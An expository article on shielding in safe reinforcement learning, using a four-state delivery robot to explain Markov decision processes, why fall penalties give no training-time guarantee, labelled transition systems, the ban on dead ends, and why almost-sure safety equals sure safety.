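# Labelled transition systems as abstractions of Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning

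## Reinforcement learning, Markov decision processes and safety

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent or learner, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent works out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its long-run reward. The method drew wide public attention through AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare among other uses of reinforcement learning.

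In reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a reward to maximise instead of telling it which actions are right. This assumes that a goal can be expressed as a reward signal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the usual name for this assumption, the reward hypothesis, and illustrates it with a maze in which a reward of −1 per time step encourages the agent to find the shortest path.

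The agent has no evidence about an action until it has tried it, and it usually needs several tries. So it has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploration (trying something else to see what happens). An agent that never explores may settle permanently on a mediocre policy. A simple way to combine the two is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the best one it knows.

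A bad try in a board game loses one game, but outside a simulator it can do far more harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world in order to learn. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports about 9,600 falls of a simulated legged robot during training, even with a recovery controller that had a 97% catch rate. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) write that an exploring agent "will necessarily execute potentially devastatingly unsafe actions". This is a fair claim about an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and explores all of it. The discussion below considers whether it still holds for an agent that starts with a little knowledge.

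### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the present state and action. Another common simplification, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out at the start, is that the agent observes the state completely.

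Take a delivery robot with four states: Dock, Corridor, Ledge and Fallen.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | Dock (1) |
| Dock | go | Corridor (1) |
| Corridor | slow | Dock (0.5), Corridor (0.5) |
| Corridor | fast | Dock (0.99), Ledge (0.01) |
| Ledge | retreat | Corridor (0.8), Fallen (0.2) |
| Ledge | stay | Ledge (0.95), Fallen (0.05) |
| Fallen | none yet | |

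The robot earns a reward of 1 each time it returns to the Dock from the Corridor and 0 for waiting at the Dock. The state Fallen has no actions for now, so a run that reaches it ends there.

A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. The sequence Dock, go, Corridor, fast, Ledge, retreat, Corridor, slow, Dock is a run. Given those actions, its probability is only 1 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004, but the definition does not distinguish between likely and unlikely runs. The sequence Dock, go, Ledge is not a run, because "go" never leads to the Ledge.

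A policy, stated exactly, gives each action a probability in each state. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, and actions that are unavailable there get zero. "Always go, always slow" is a policy for the Dock and the Corridor, and so is "always go, then toss a coin between slow and fast". To compare policies, the learner needs a single number for a whole run, and the usual choice is the discounted return

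$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

For the robot, that policy may well be reckless. A round trip takes three steps on average with "slow" and normally two with "fast". With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a start at the Dock, always going slow has an expected return of about 33. Always going fast, and retreating whenever the robot lands on the Ledge, has an expected return of about 45, even though a fall ends all further reward. A learner trained only on these rewards will therefore choose "fast" if it learns well.

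### "Never" and "hardly ever"

Nothing so far marks falling as unsafe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines a safety property as a set of safe states, and a run is safe if it never leaves that set. For the robot, the safe states are Dock, Corridor and Ledge, and the only unsafe state is Fallen. Ledge counts as safe even though both actions there can end in a fall, because the property excludes only states where harm has already occurred. Working out which states lead to harm is a separate task.

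*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety specification as a statement that "something bad should never happen". The paper makes this precise by requiring that every violation show up within a finite stretch of behaviour, after which no continuation can repair it. "The water tank never falls below one litre" only requires the system to stay inside a set of states, whereas checking "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" requires some memory of the past. A designer can usually build that memory into the state, which turns the second kind of property into the first.

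All of these require that something never happens, which is stricter than requiring that it happen with low probability. Under "always slow", the robot moves between Dock and Corridor, and no run of any length reaches the Ledge or Fallen. Under "always fast, then retreat", each attempt at the Corridor ends in a fall with probability 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Over a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one fall is about 86%. If the robot keeps working, it eventually falls with probability 1, after 495 deliveries on average. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that an event with a small but constant chance at every step is certain to happen eventually.

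Not every task needs a guarantee that safety constraints are never violated. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and accepts soft ones where the system can recover or where the learner is exploring in a simulator. Hard constraints also require an accurate model and tend to make behaviour over-cautious. Rare violations are acceptable for a robot that drops half a metre onto a mat, but the rest of the argument assumes a robot for which no violation is acceptable.

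### Why a penalty for falling gives no guarantee

The obvious remedy is to keep the learning method and change the reward. If each fall subtracts $p$ points from the reward, the learner will learn from experience that falling is bad.

This can be an entirely correct description of the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the break-even penalty for the robot is about 131. Below that, hurrying still has the higher expected return. Above it, the best policy is to go slow, and the robot never falls. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows more generally that, under a stated assumption, there is a threshold penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. It also notes that this threshold can be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted. The effect is small for the robot, whose break-even penalty rises to about 183 when $\gamma$ falls to 0.9. But calculating the break-even penalty of 131 requires knowing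 that "fast" leads to the Ledge with probability 0.01 and that "retreat" fails with probability 0.2, so a designer without those numbers has to guess the penalty.

Even if the guessed penalty is large enough, the result applies only to the policy at the end of successful learning, not to the robot's behaviour during training. The robot receives the penalty only when it reaches Fallen, so it cannot learn from the penalty until it has fallen once. Before that first fall, training is the same whether the penalty is 200 or two million.

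Falls also continue after the first one. Suppose the learner already prefers "slow" in the Corridor and "retreat" on the Ledge, and explores with ε = 0.1. One decision in ten is then random, and half of the random decisions in the Corridor are "fast". The chance that a given decision in the Corridor leads to a fall is roughly 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand. Over ten thousand such decisions, the chance of at least one fall is a little under two in three. Raising the penalty $p$ does not change this chance, because the calculation does not depend on $p$.

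A designer can reduce ε as training goes on, but rare events are also rare in the training data. A robot that has tried "fast" a hundred times, retreating whenever it reached the Ledge, has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of never having fallen. If it hasn't fallen, its experience suggests that "fast" is the quicker way home and carries no penalty. If exploration ends there, the robot keeps that estimate when it is deployed.

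In experiments, penalties alone did not stop learners from taking unsafe actions. *Trial without Error* (2017) compared two learners. A human overseer blocked the first learner's catastrophic actions, while the second only received large negative rewards for them. The second learner "cannot achieve zero catastrophes", because it has to try catastrophic actions to find out that they are bad, although its rate of catastrophes should ideally fall fast if the penalties are large enough. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, every crash into a wall brought a penalty and a restart. The unprotected learner collected more reward over time but was still crashing at the end. In one of their grid worlds, a learner with large penalties for unsafe actions also fell short of the best reward that the other versions reached.

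The best recent evidence in favour of penalties comes from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which tested trained policies on 10,000 episodes per method. In the first task, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to follow a winding path that deliberately strayed outside its lane. With a low penalty for leaving the lane, 1.8% of episodes were safe, compared with 100% with a high penalty. In the second task, a simulated quadrotor flew a loop that would have taken it through a ceiling if followed exactly, and the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%. However, the vehicle drove more cautiously under the high penalty, and its typical sideways error roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Even 10,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, if the episodes are independent.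 The figures also leave out what happened during training.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling write that reward engineering "does not guarantee safety in any way". This is correct about guarantees, though too harsh as a description of how penalised learners behave in practice. The same lack of a guarantee applies to limits on expected cost and bounds on the probability of a violation, which also let the learner visit unsafe states during training, as Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) observe in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. Even a safety critic, a separate component that estimates how dangerous each action is, needs examples of unsafe transitions to learn from. This matters because *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints during training as well as deployment.

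The penalised robot lacks information that it could have had before its first step. Alshiekh and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, hold that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only if somebody supplies knowledge from outside. A small amount of knowledge may be enough. Someone who has walked the robot's route can say that "fast" sometimes ends on the Ledge, and that a robot on the Ledge can fall whatever it does, without knowing whether "sometimes" means one time in a hundred or one in a million.

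The method that uses such knowledge follows the order that Brorholt and colleagues gave in 2024. It first drops the probabilities from the MDP and keeps only which next states each action can lead to, which gives a labelled transition system. From that system, it computes for each state the actions after which the agent can still avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The rule that allows only these actions is called a shield. The learner then explores and optimises as before in the original MDP, with its probabilities and rewards, but chooses only from the actions that the shield allows.

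## Labelled transition systems and the ban on dead ends

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling define a labelled transition system (LTS) as a triple $(S, Act, T)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $Act$ is a set of actions, and $T \subseteq S \times Act \times S$ is the transition relation. A triple $(s, a, s')$ in $T$ means that taking action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. $T$ contains no probabilities. For the delivery robot, it includes both (Corridor, fast, Dock) and (Corridor, fast, Ledge), but not the fact that "fast" leads to the Dock 99 times as often as to the Ledge.

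The robot's table contains ten such triples, and none of them starts in Fallen. They do not yet form an LTS, because the definition also requires that $T$ have no dead ends, meaning that in every state at least one action must lead somewhere. The requirement matters because careless handling of states and actions that lead nowhere can produce a shield that lets the robot hurry onto the Ledge.

### Where transition systems come from

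Robert Keller introduced these systems in 1976, as "named transition systems", to verify parallel programs. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen, describes them as directed graphs that model hardware and software. A traffic light's state is its current colour. A running program's state is the value of every variable and the position of the next statement, and executing that statement is a transition. Model checking is the automated search of such a graph for behaviour that breaks a requirement.

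The textbook version also includes a set of initial states, a list of basic facts such as "the customer has paid", and a record of which facts are true in which state. Shielding doesn't need the facts or the record because a safety property is already a set of states, and it doesn't need initial states because a shield has to work from every state in which safety is still attainable.

A more important difference is who makes the choices. In the textbook, the system can follow any outgoing transition, and the probability of each is unknown. A learner makes only part of the choice. In the Corridor, the robot chooses between "slow" and "fast", but it doesn't control whether "fast" ends at the Dock or on the Ledge.

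Finite automata and Kripke structures are easy to confuse with LTSs. A finite automaton also has states and labelled transitions, but it adds a start state and a set of accepting states because its purpose is to accept or reject strings of symbols. A Kripke structure labels its states rather than its transitions. Its transition relation must be total, which means that every state has at least one successor, so a state in which the system has halted needs a transition back to itself. The ban on dead ends in an LTS is the same requirement, applied to transitions labelled with actions.

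### Enabled actions and strategies

An action is enabled in a state if it has at least one possible next state there. In symbols, the set of enabled actions in $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \{a \in Act \mid \exists s' : (s, a, s') \in T\}.$$

For the robot, $\mathcal{E}(\text{Dock})$ contains "wait" and "go", $\mathcal{E}(\text{Corridor})$ contains "slow" and "fast", and $\mathcal{E}(\text{Ledge})$ contains "retreat" and "stay". $\mathcal{E}(\text{Fallen})$ is empty.

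A strategy $\sigma$ assigns each state $s$ a nonempty set of enabled actions, so $\emptyset \neq \sigma(s) \subseteq \mathcal{E}(s)$. A policy also gives each action a probability. Strategies here depend only on the current state because, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling note, safety properties of this kind never require memory.

A strategy needs a non-empty shortlist of enabled actions for every state, so one dead end anywhere in the system leaves the robot with no strategy, and therefore no shield. A state with two enabled actions has three non-empty shortlists (either action alone, or both), so three such states would give the robot 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. But Fallen has no enabled actions and therefore no non-empty shortlist, which makes the number of strategies 27 × 0 = 0. Even "always slow", which never comes near Fallen, does not count as a strategy.

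The condition that prevents this is

$$\forall s \in S \;\; \exists a \in Act \;\; \exists s' \in S : (s, a, s') \in T.$$

The ban on dead ends requires only that each state have at least one enabled action. The robot has six actions, but only two are enabled at the Dock, where "retreat" has no meaning. In the matching definition of an MDP, the probabilities for a state and an action add up to 1 if the action is available and to 0 if it is not, and each state likewise needs at least one available action.

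Combining two strategies by keeping only the actions that both allow can also leave a state with no allowed actions. This happens in the Corridor if one strategy allows only "slow" and the other allows only "fast". Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling therefore combine strategies only if they share at least one allowed action in every state. Deleting the transitions that a single strategy disallows always leaves at least one action in each state, so the result is again an LTS.

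Control engineers call a state with no enabled inputs "blocking" and a system without such states "non-blocking", as in *Logarithmic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020). The ban on blocking states is a convention that makes the theory shorter, and it isn't always needed. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) list several earlier methods that assume non-blocking systems, then offer a framework that allows blocking.

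### Runs that go on for ever

A shield is supposed to keep the robot safe forever, which makes sense only if the robot's runs can go on forever. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling define a run as a finite sequence, but the ban on dead ends means that any run can be extended indefinitely, because every state has an enabled action and every enabled action leads to a next state.

Without the ban, a finite run could end either because the observer stopped watching or because no further transition was possible. Baier and Katoen call a state terminal if it has no outgoing transitions and a path maximal if it cannot be prolonged, so a maximal path is either infinite or ends in a terminal state. They then assume that no terminal states exist, an assumption "made for simplicity" that they do not consider a serious restriction. The theory can be adapted to allow terminal states, but its definitions must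 then distinguish complete finite paths from unfinished ones.

Whether a terminal state is a fault depends on the system. A sequential program reaches one when it finishes. In a system of parallel parts, a terminal state usually indicates a design error, as in Baier and Katoen's example of two traffic lights at a crossing. The lights can change only by taking certain steps jointly, and both start on red. Each needs a step that the other is not ready to take, so both stay red forever. The crossing still satisfies the safety property that the lights are never green at the same time. Checking a safety property alone therefore cannot distinguish a working system from a deadlocked one.

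### Actions with no successors

A shield allows an action if all its possible next states are acceptable. Let $W$ be the set of acceptable states. The obvious way to write the test for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\forall s' : (s, a, s') \in T \Rightarrow s' \in W.$$

Checking that all of an action's next states are safe has a flaw, because an action with no next states also passes. The claim "every next state is safe" is then vacuously true, just as "every elephant in the kitchen is asleep" is true of a kitchen without elephants.

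Suppose a programmer applies this test to the robot, starting with $W$ = {Dock, Corridor, Ledge}. On the Ledge, "retreat" and "stay" both fail, because each can lead to Fallen. But "wait" passes, because $T$ contains no triple that begins (Ledge, wait). The Ledge therefore seems to have a safe action and remains in $W$. In the Corridor, "fast" leads to the Dock or the Ledge, both in $W$, so the finished shield allows it. If the robot then reaches the Ledge, the shield blocks the two actions it can perform there and allows only actions it cannot perform.

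The correct test adds a clause. With $\mathrm{Post}(s, a)$ for the set of next states of $a$ in $s$, it reads

$$\mathrm{Post}(s, a) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq W.$$

Now "wait" fails on the Ledge, so no action passes there and the Ledge drops out of $W$. "Fast" then fails in the Corridor, but "slow" still passes.

The ban on dead ends rules out states with no enabled actions. At such a state, every action passes the careless test and none passes the correct one, so two programmers could reach opposite conclusions about the same state. The ban would not have caught this mistake at the Ledge, because the Ledge has four outgoing transitions. Excluding "wait" there requires checking whether the action is enabled.

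Published definitions do leave out the extra clause requiring an action to lead somewhere. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, divide a continuous space of positions and speeds into grid cells and allow an action in a cell if every cell it can lead to is safe. Leaving out the clause is harmless if every action has an outcome in every cell, as is usually the case for a physical system. But if a programmer discarded every outcome beyond the edge of the grid, driving off the grid would have no successors, and the shield would allow it.

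The same gap appears in a proof in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017). The proof has to show that, for every input a coarse model allows, the coarse model covers whatever the real system does next. Where the coarse model allows no inputs, this condition is "trivially satisfied", and a controller that relied on it could reach a state where it has no input to apply. The paper therefore proves separately, by the same line of argument, that there are no blocking states.

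### Giving Fallen a way to continue

The simplest repair for a terminal state is a self-loop, a transition from the state back to itself. The robot gets a new action, "halt", which is enabled only in Fallen and leads to Fallen with probability 1 and reward 0. The system now has eleven transitions and no dead ends:

| State | Enabled actions and their possible next states | Marking |
|---|---|---|
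| Dock | wait: Dock; go: Corridor | safe |
| Corridor | slow: Dock, Corridor; fast: Dock, Ledge | safe |
| Ledge | retreat: Corridor, Fallen; stay: Ledge, Fallen | safe |
| Fallen | halt: Fallen | unsafe |

There are again 27 strategies, because Fallen now has exactly one shortlist. The expected returns stay the same because a fallen robot still gets no reward. Reinforcement learning researchers often model the end of a task this way. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a terminal state as one that returns to itself with probability 1 and gives no reward afterwards.

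Baier and Katoen instead suggest keeping the terminal state as it is and adding a transition from it to a new stop state, which has the self-loop. The stop state is a sink, meaning that no run can leave it. A designer can also include states for the possible endings in the model from the start, such as Finished for a robot that has completed its shift, alongside Fallen. Fatemi and colleagues separate positive and negative terminal states in this way.

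Each of these repairs requires the designer to decide whether to mark the end state as safe or unsafe, because the transitions are the same either way. After the repair, a run that reaches the end state stays there for ever, so the marking determines whether stopping counts as success. Suppose the robot's battery can run flat in the Corridor, and the designer adds a state Stranded with a self-loop. If the only concern is falling, Stranded is safe, and the shield allows the robot to run its battery down. If a stranded robot would block a fire exit, Stranded is unsafe, and the shield must block every action that could lead there, which may include "go".

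Marking a stop state shared by all endings as safe or unsafe also needs care. Marking it unsafe means that a robot violates the safety property just by finishing its shift. The designer can mark it safe as long as Fallen remains a separate unsafe state that leads to it, because a run that has passed through Fallen is already unsafe. If the designer merges Fallen and Finished into one state, neither marking is correct for both outcomes.

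Software can add the self-loops automatically. According to the manual page *Loading And Building A Model*, PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, finds states with no way out and "fixes" them with self-loops by default. It also prints a warning, because such states sometimes come from modelling errors. For example, if a designer forgot to enter the two Ledge actions, the automatic repair would let the robot stay on the Ledge for ever. The Ledge is marked "safe", so a shield computed from this model would allow "fast". For a safety model, it is better to switch the automatic repair off, because PRISM then reports an error and the designer has a chance to notice the missing rows.

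### Other meanings of "dead end"

In neighbouring fields, researchers use "dead end" for states that have many outgoing transitions. In planning, where an agent has to reach a goal, it usually means a state from which the goal is unreachable. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines it precisely as a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is 0 under every policy. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the standard planning model assumes there are no such states, so it cannot describe an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. They propose three broader models that allow dead ends.

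This assumption also bans dead ends, but adding a self-loop does not satisfy it. If the robot's goal is the Dock, Fallen is a planning dead end with or without "halt". Conversely, a goal state where the task ends has no outgoing transitions, but it is not a planning dead end.

In reinforcement learning, a dead end is usually a state from which a bad outcome is unavoidable. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), an agent in a dead end keeps acting for a while but reaches an undesired terminal state whatever it does. The conference slides add that the agent receives a signal when it enters the terminal state but none when it enters the dead end, which may come much earlier. In the 2021 medical study, a dead end is a condition from which an intensive-care patient will die under any sequence of treatments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning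 with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) also assumes that the episode ends within a fixed number of steps once the agent is in a dead end.

The Ledge is not a dead end in any of these senses. It has outgoing transitions, and the Dock is reachable from it through the Corridor. A fall is also avoidable in the probabilistic sense, since a robot that retreats and then always goes slow falls with probability only 0.2. Without "retreat", the robot could only stay until it fell, after 20 steps on average. The Ledge would then be a dead end in the senses used in planning and reinforcement learning, but it would still be a legitimate state of an LTS.

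| State | No transition out | Dock out of reach | Fall certain | No strategy rules out a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | no | no | no | no |
| Ledge | no | no | no | yes |
| Ledge without "retreat" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fallen without "halt" | yes | yes | already happened | yes |
| Fallen with "halt" | no | yes | already happened | yes |

A shield must use the last column, which is stricter than testing whether a fall is certain. Fatemi and colleagues propose capping the probability of choosing each action at the best achievable chance of avoiding a bad outcome afterwards. For "fast" in the Corridor, that chance is 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998, so their rule would let the robot choose "fast" up to 99.8% of the time, whereas a shield forbids it altogether.

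A shield cannot guarantee the robot's safety on the Ledge, because a strategy must allow at least one enabled action there and both can end in a fall. The definition of a shield therefore requires safety only from winning states, the states from which some strategy keeps every possible run safe. The Dock and the Corridor are winning states and the Ledge is not, so a shield can last protect the robot at the choice between "slow" and "fast".

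## Replacing probabilities by possibilities

One rule turns the robot's table of probabilities into a list of transitions. Given an MDP with transition probabilities $P$, the induced transition system has the same states, the same actions and the transition relation

$$T = \{(s, a, s') \mid P(s, a, s') > 0\}.$$

A probability of 0.99 and a probability of 0.01 both become "can happen", and a probability of 0 becomes "cannot happen". Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, who define the induced system this way, view it as an abstraction of the MDP. For the robot, with "halt" included, the rule gives

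$$\begin{aligned}
T = \{\,&(\text{Dock}, \text{wait}, \text{Dock}),\ (\text{Dock}, \text{go}, \text{Corridor}),\\
&(\text{Corridor}, \text{slow}, \text{Dock}),\ (\text{Corridor}, \text{slow}, \text{Corridor}),\\
&(\text{Corridor}, \text{fast}, \text{Dock}),\ (\text{Corridor}, \text{fast}, \text{Ledge}),\\
&(\text{Ledge}, \text{retreat}, \text{Corridor}),\ (\text{Ledge}, \text{retreat}, \text{Fallen}),\\
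&(\text{Ledge}, \text{stay}, \text{Ledge}),\ (\text{Ledge}, \text{stay}, \text{Fallen}),\\
&(\text{Fallen}, \text{halt}, \text{Fallen})\,\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Four states and seven actions allow 4 × 7 × 4 = 112 triples, and only these eleven have positive probability. The induced system has as many states as the MDP, although the word "abstraction" often suggests a smaller model. It leaves out only the probabilities and the rewards, since the definition of an LTS includes neither.

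The induced system counts as an LTS only if it has no dead ends. It has none if every state of the MDP has at least one available action. When an action $a$ is available in a state $s$, the probabilities $P(s, a, s')$ add up to 1 over all next states $s'$, so at least one of them is positive. The corresponding triple $(s, a, s')$ belongs to $T$, and $s$ is not a dead end. An unavailable action has only zero probabilities and contributes no triples, so the available actions of the MDP are exactly the enabled actions of the induced system.

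### Why safety does not depend on the probabilities

The shield comes from the LTS but the learner acts in the MDP, so the method needs a claim that links the two: for any finite MDP, policy and start state, the policy is safe with probability 1 exactly when none of its runs is unsafe. A policy's runs are those in which it gives every chosen action positive probability. Calculating the probability of staying safe seems to require the MDP, whereas looking for an unsafe run requires only the LTS. A policy is usually said to meet a requirement "almost surely" if it meets it with probability 1, and "surely" if it meets it in every run. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) also uses these terms. In these terms, the claim is that a policy is almost surely safe exactly when it is surely safe.

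Replacing probabilities by possibilities relies on the MDP and its LTS having the same runs. A sequence is a run of the MDP if every step has positive probability, and a run of the LTS if every step is in $T$. These conditions are equivalent because $T$ contains exactly the steps with positive probability. The replacement also relies on each policy having a counterpart in the LTS, the strategy that allows every action to which the policy gives positive probability. This strategy allows at least one action in every state, because the policy's probabilities there add up to 1.

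Another premise is that a safety violation happens after finitely many steps. An unsafe run has a first state outside the safe set, and the part of the run up to that state is a finite run.

The remaining premise is that a possible finite run has positive probability. Under a policy $\pi$, the run $s_0 a_0 s_1 \dots s_k$ has probability

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \pi(s_i, a_i) \cdot P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}).$$

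The probability of the run is a product of finitely many positive factors, so it is positive. For example, if the robot always chooses the actions in the run Dock, go, Corridor, fast, Ledge, retreat, Fallen, the run has probability 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If it chooses "fast" only one time in ten, the probability drops to 0.0002, which is still positive.

Suppose that a policy has an unsafe run. The part of the run up to the first unsafe state has positive probability, so the policy violates safety with at least that probability and is safe with probability less than 1. Conversely, suppose that no run of the policy is unsafe. A violation would then have to include a step of probability 0. A finite MDP has only countably many finite sequences of states and actions, so those that include such a step have total probability 0, and the policy is safe with probability 1.

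*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) sketches this argument for an agent that does not know which of several MDPs it is in. Its product formula allows the probability of an action to depend on the whole history, not only on the current state, so it covers a learner that keeps changing its policy during training in response to what has happened. Every factor along a possible run is still positive, so the argument still works. However, it requires a finite or countable set of states. In a continuous space, moving to any one exact state is likely to have probability 0, as *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (2017) points out, so the rule for building $T$ needs a different form.

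The claim also implies that no policy is safe with probability 1 from a non-winning state such as the Ledge, where no strategy keeps every run safe. In an ordinary finite MDP, policies cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 from such a state either, because, as Chatterjee and colleagues recall, some policy would then reach 1. This holds for safety and for a much wider class of goals. From the Ledge, the best possible chance of staying safe is 0.8.

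### Changing the robot's probabilities

If the argument is right, changing the probabilities should not change the safety verdict as long as no positive probability becomes 0 and no 0 becomes positive. Suppose polishing the floor raises the probability that "fast" leads to the Ledge from 0.01 to 0.3. $T$ still consists of the same eleven triples. "Fast" can still lead to a fall and "slow" still cannot, so a shield computed before the polishing remains correct.

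Suppose instead that a railing reduces the probability to 0. The triple (Corridor, fast, Ledge) then disappears from $T$, and "fast" leads only to the Dock. The Ledge is as dangerous as before, but no run from the Dock reaches it, so a shield can allow "fast".

| Probability that "fast" leads to the Ledge | Triples in $T$ | Can hurrying end in a fall? | Chance of a fall per attempt, if the robot retreats | Expected return of "always fast" |
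|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no | 0 | about 50 |
| 0.01 | 11 | yes | 0.002 | about 45 |
| 0.3 | 11 | yes | 0.06 | about 9 |

The verdict on "fast" changes as soon as the probability rises above 0, then stays the same up to 1. (At exactly 1, $T$ would change again, because "fast" could no longer lead to the Dock.) A probability of one in a billion therefore has the same effect on the shield as 0.3. This follows from the requirement of zero risk, so anyone who finds it unreasonable would have to change that requirement rather than the way the shield is computed.

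The last two columns show what the LTS leaves out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return of "always slow" is about 33 in all three cases. An agent that maximizes only reward should hurry when the probability is below about 0.044 and go slow when it is above. $T$ does not change at this threshold, so the LTS cannot be used to rank actions by reward. It also cannot be used to tell a small risk from a large one. Over ten attempts at the Corridor, the robot has about a 2% chance of falling when the probability is 0.01 and about a 46% chance when it is 0.3, but the transition system is the same.

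In return, the designer does not need accurate probabilities. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014) gives this as a reason for asking whether a robot achieves its task with probability 1, because errors in the probabilities do not change the answer if the support is right. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) makes the same case for any system that a designer can model only approximately. If the designer leaves out a real transition to the Ledge, however, the support is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

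### Goals that the robot must eventually reach

Unlike "the robot never falls", the requirement "the robot eventually gets back to the Dock" can fail in the LTS even when it holds with probability 1 in the MDP. Under "always slow", the LTS has a run in which the robot enters the Corridor and every "slow" leaves it there, so it never reaches the Dock. In the MDP, the chance that $n$ attempts in a row all fail is $0.5^n$, which is about one in a thousand after ten attempts and one in a million after twenty. The chance of never getting out is therefore 0, and the robot returns to the Dock with probability 1.

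Only the premise about finite violations fails. However long the robot has been stuck, it may still get out on the next attempt, so no finite part of the run violates the requirement. The requirement is violated only by the infinite run in which the robot never gets out, and the probability of that run is an infinite product of factors of 0.5, which is 0.

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a pack of cards that has one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and then has one guess at the missing card. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have turned up, which takes about 230 looks on average, guesses correctly with probability 1. But the same card could come up every time, with probability 0, and then the player would never guess.

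The gap affects bad events as well as good ones. A robot that always hurries and always retreats falls sooner or later with probability 1, yet the LTS has a run in which "fast" leads to the Dock every time. We can therefore conclude from this reading of the LTS that the robot may fall, but not that it will.

If every run of a policy in the LTS reaches a goal, the policy reaches that goal in the MDP with probability 1. The converse can fail, so a designer who relies on the LTS to check eventual goals will reject some policies that would have worked.

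#### Fairness assumptions

A designer can remove this pessimism by ignoring runs in which an outcome remains possible but never happens. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (2026) traces the idea of replacing randomness with such fairness assumptions back to early work on probabilistic programs. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) defines one widely used version, state-action fairness. A run is fair in this sense if, whenever it takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ infinitely often, each possible next state follows infinitely often. The endless loop in the Corridor is unfair because the robot takes "slow" there infinitely often and the Dock never follows. In every fair run under "always slow", the robot gets back.

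For goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", the fairness assumption gives the right answer. Aminof and colleagues show that a policy with finite memory reaches its target in every fair run if and only if it reaches it with probability 1. Fair runs together have probability 1, so a policy that reaches the target in all of them reaches it with probability 1. For the converse, suppose that a fair run misses the target. Because the model is finite, the run ends up in a group of states that has no exit, and because the run is fair, it visits every state in the group. The target is therefore outside the group. The finite part of the run that leads into the group has positive probability, and the target can't be reached afterwards, so the policy misses the target with positive probability. The proof for safety also relies on a finite run having positive probability.

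The equivalence fails for more detailed goals. Suppose the robot must return to the Dock at least once on its first "slow" after leaving it. In one possible run, the first "slow" of every trip leaves the robot in the Corridor and the second takes it to the Dock. This run is fair because both outcomes occur infinitely often, but the robot never returns on the first attempt. In the MDP, each trip has a 50% chance of success, so the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1. State-action fairness ensures only that single transitions recur, while randomness also ensures that every finite pattern of outcomes occurs if it has infinitely many chances to.

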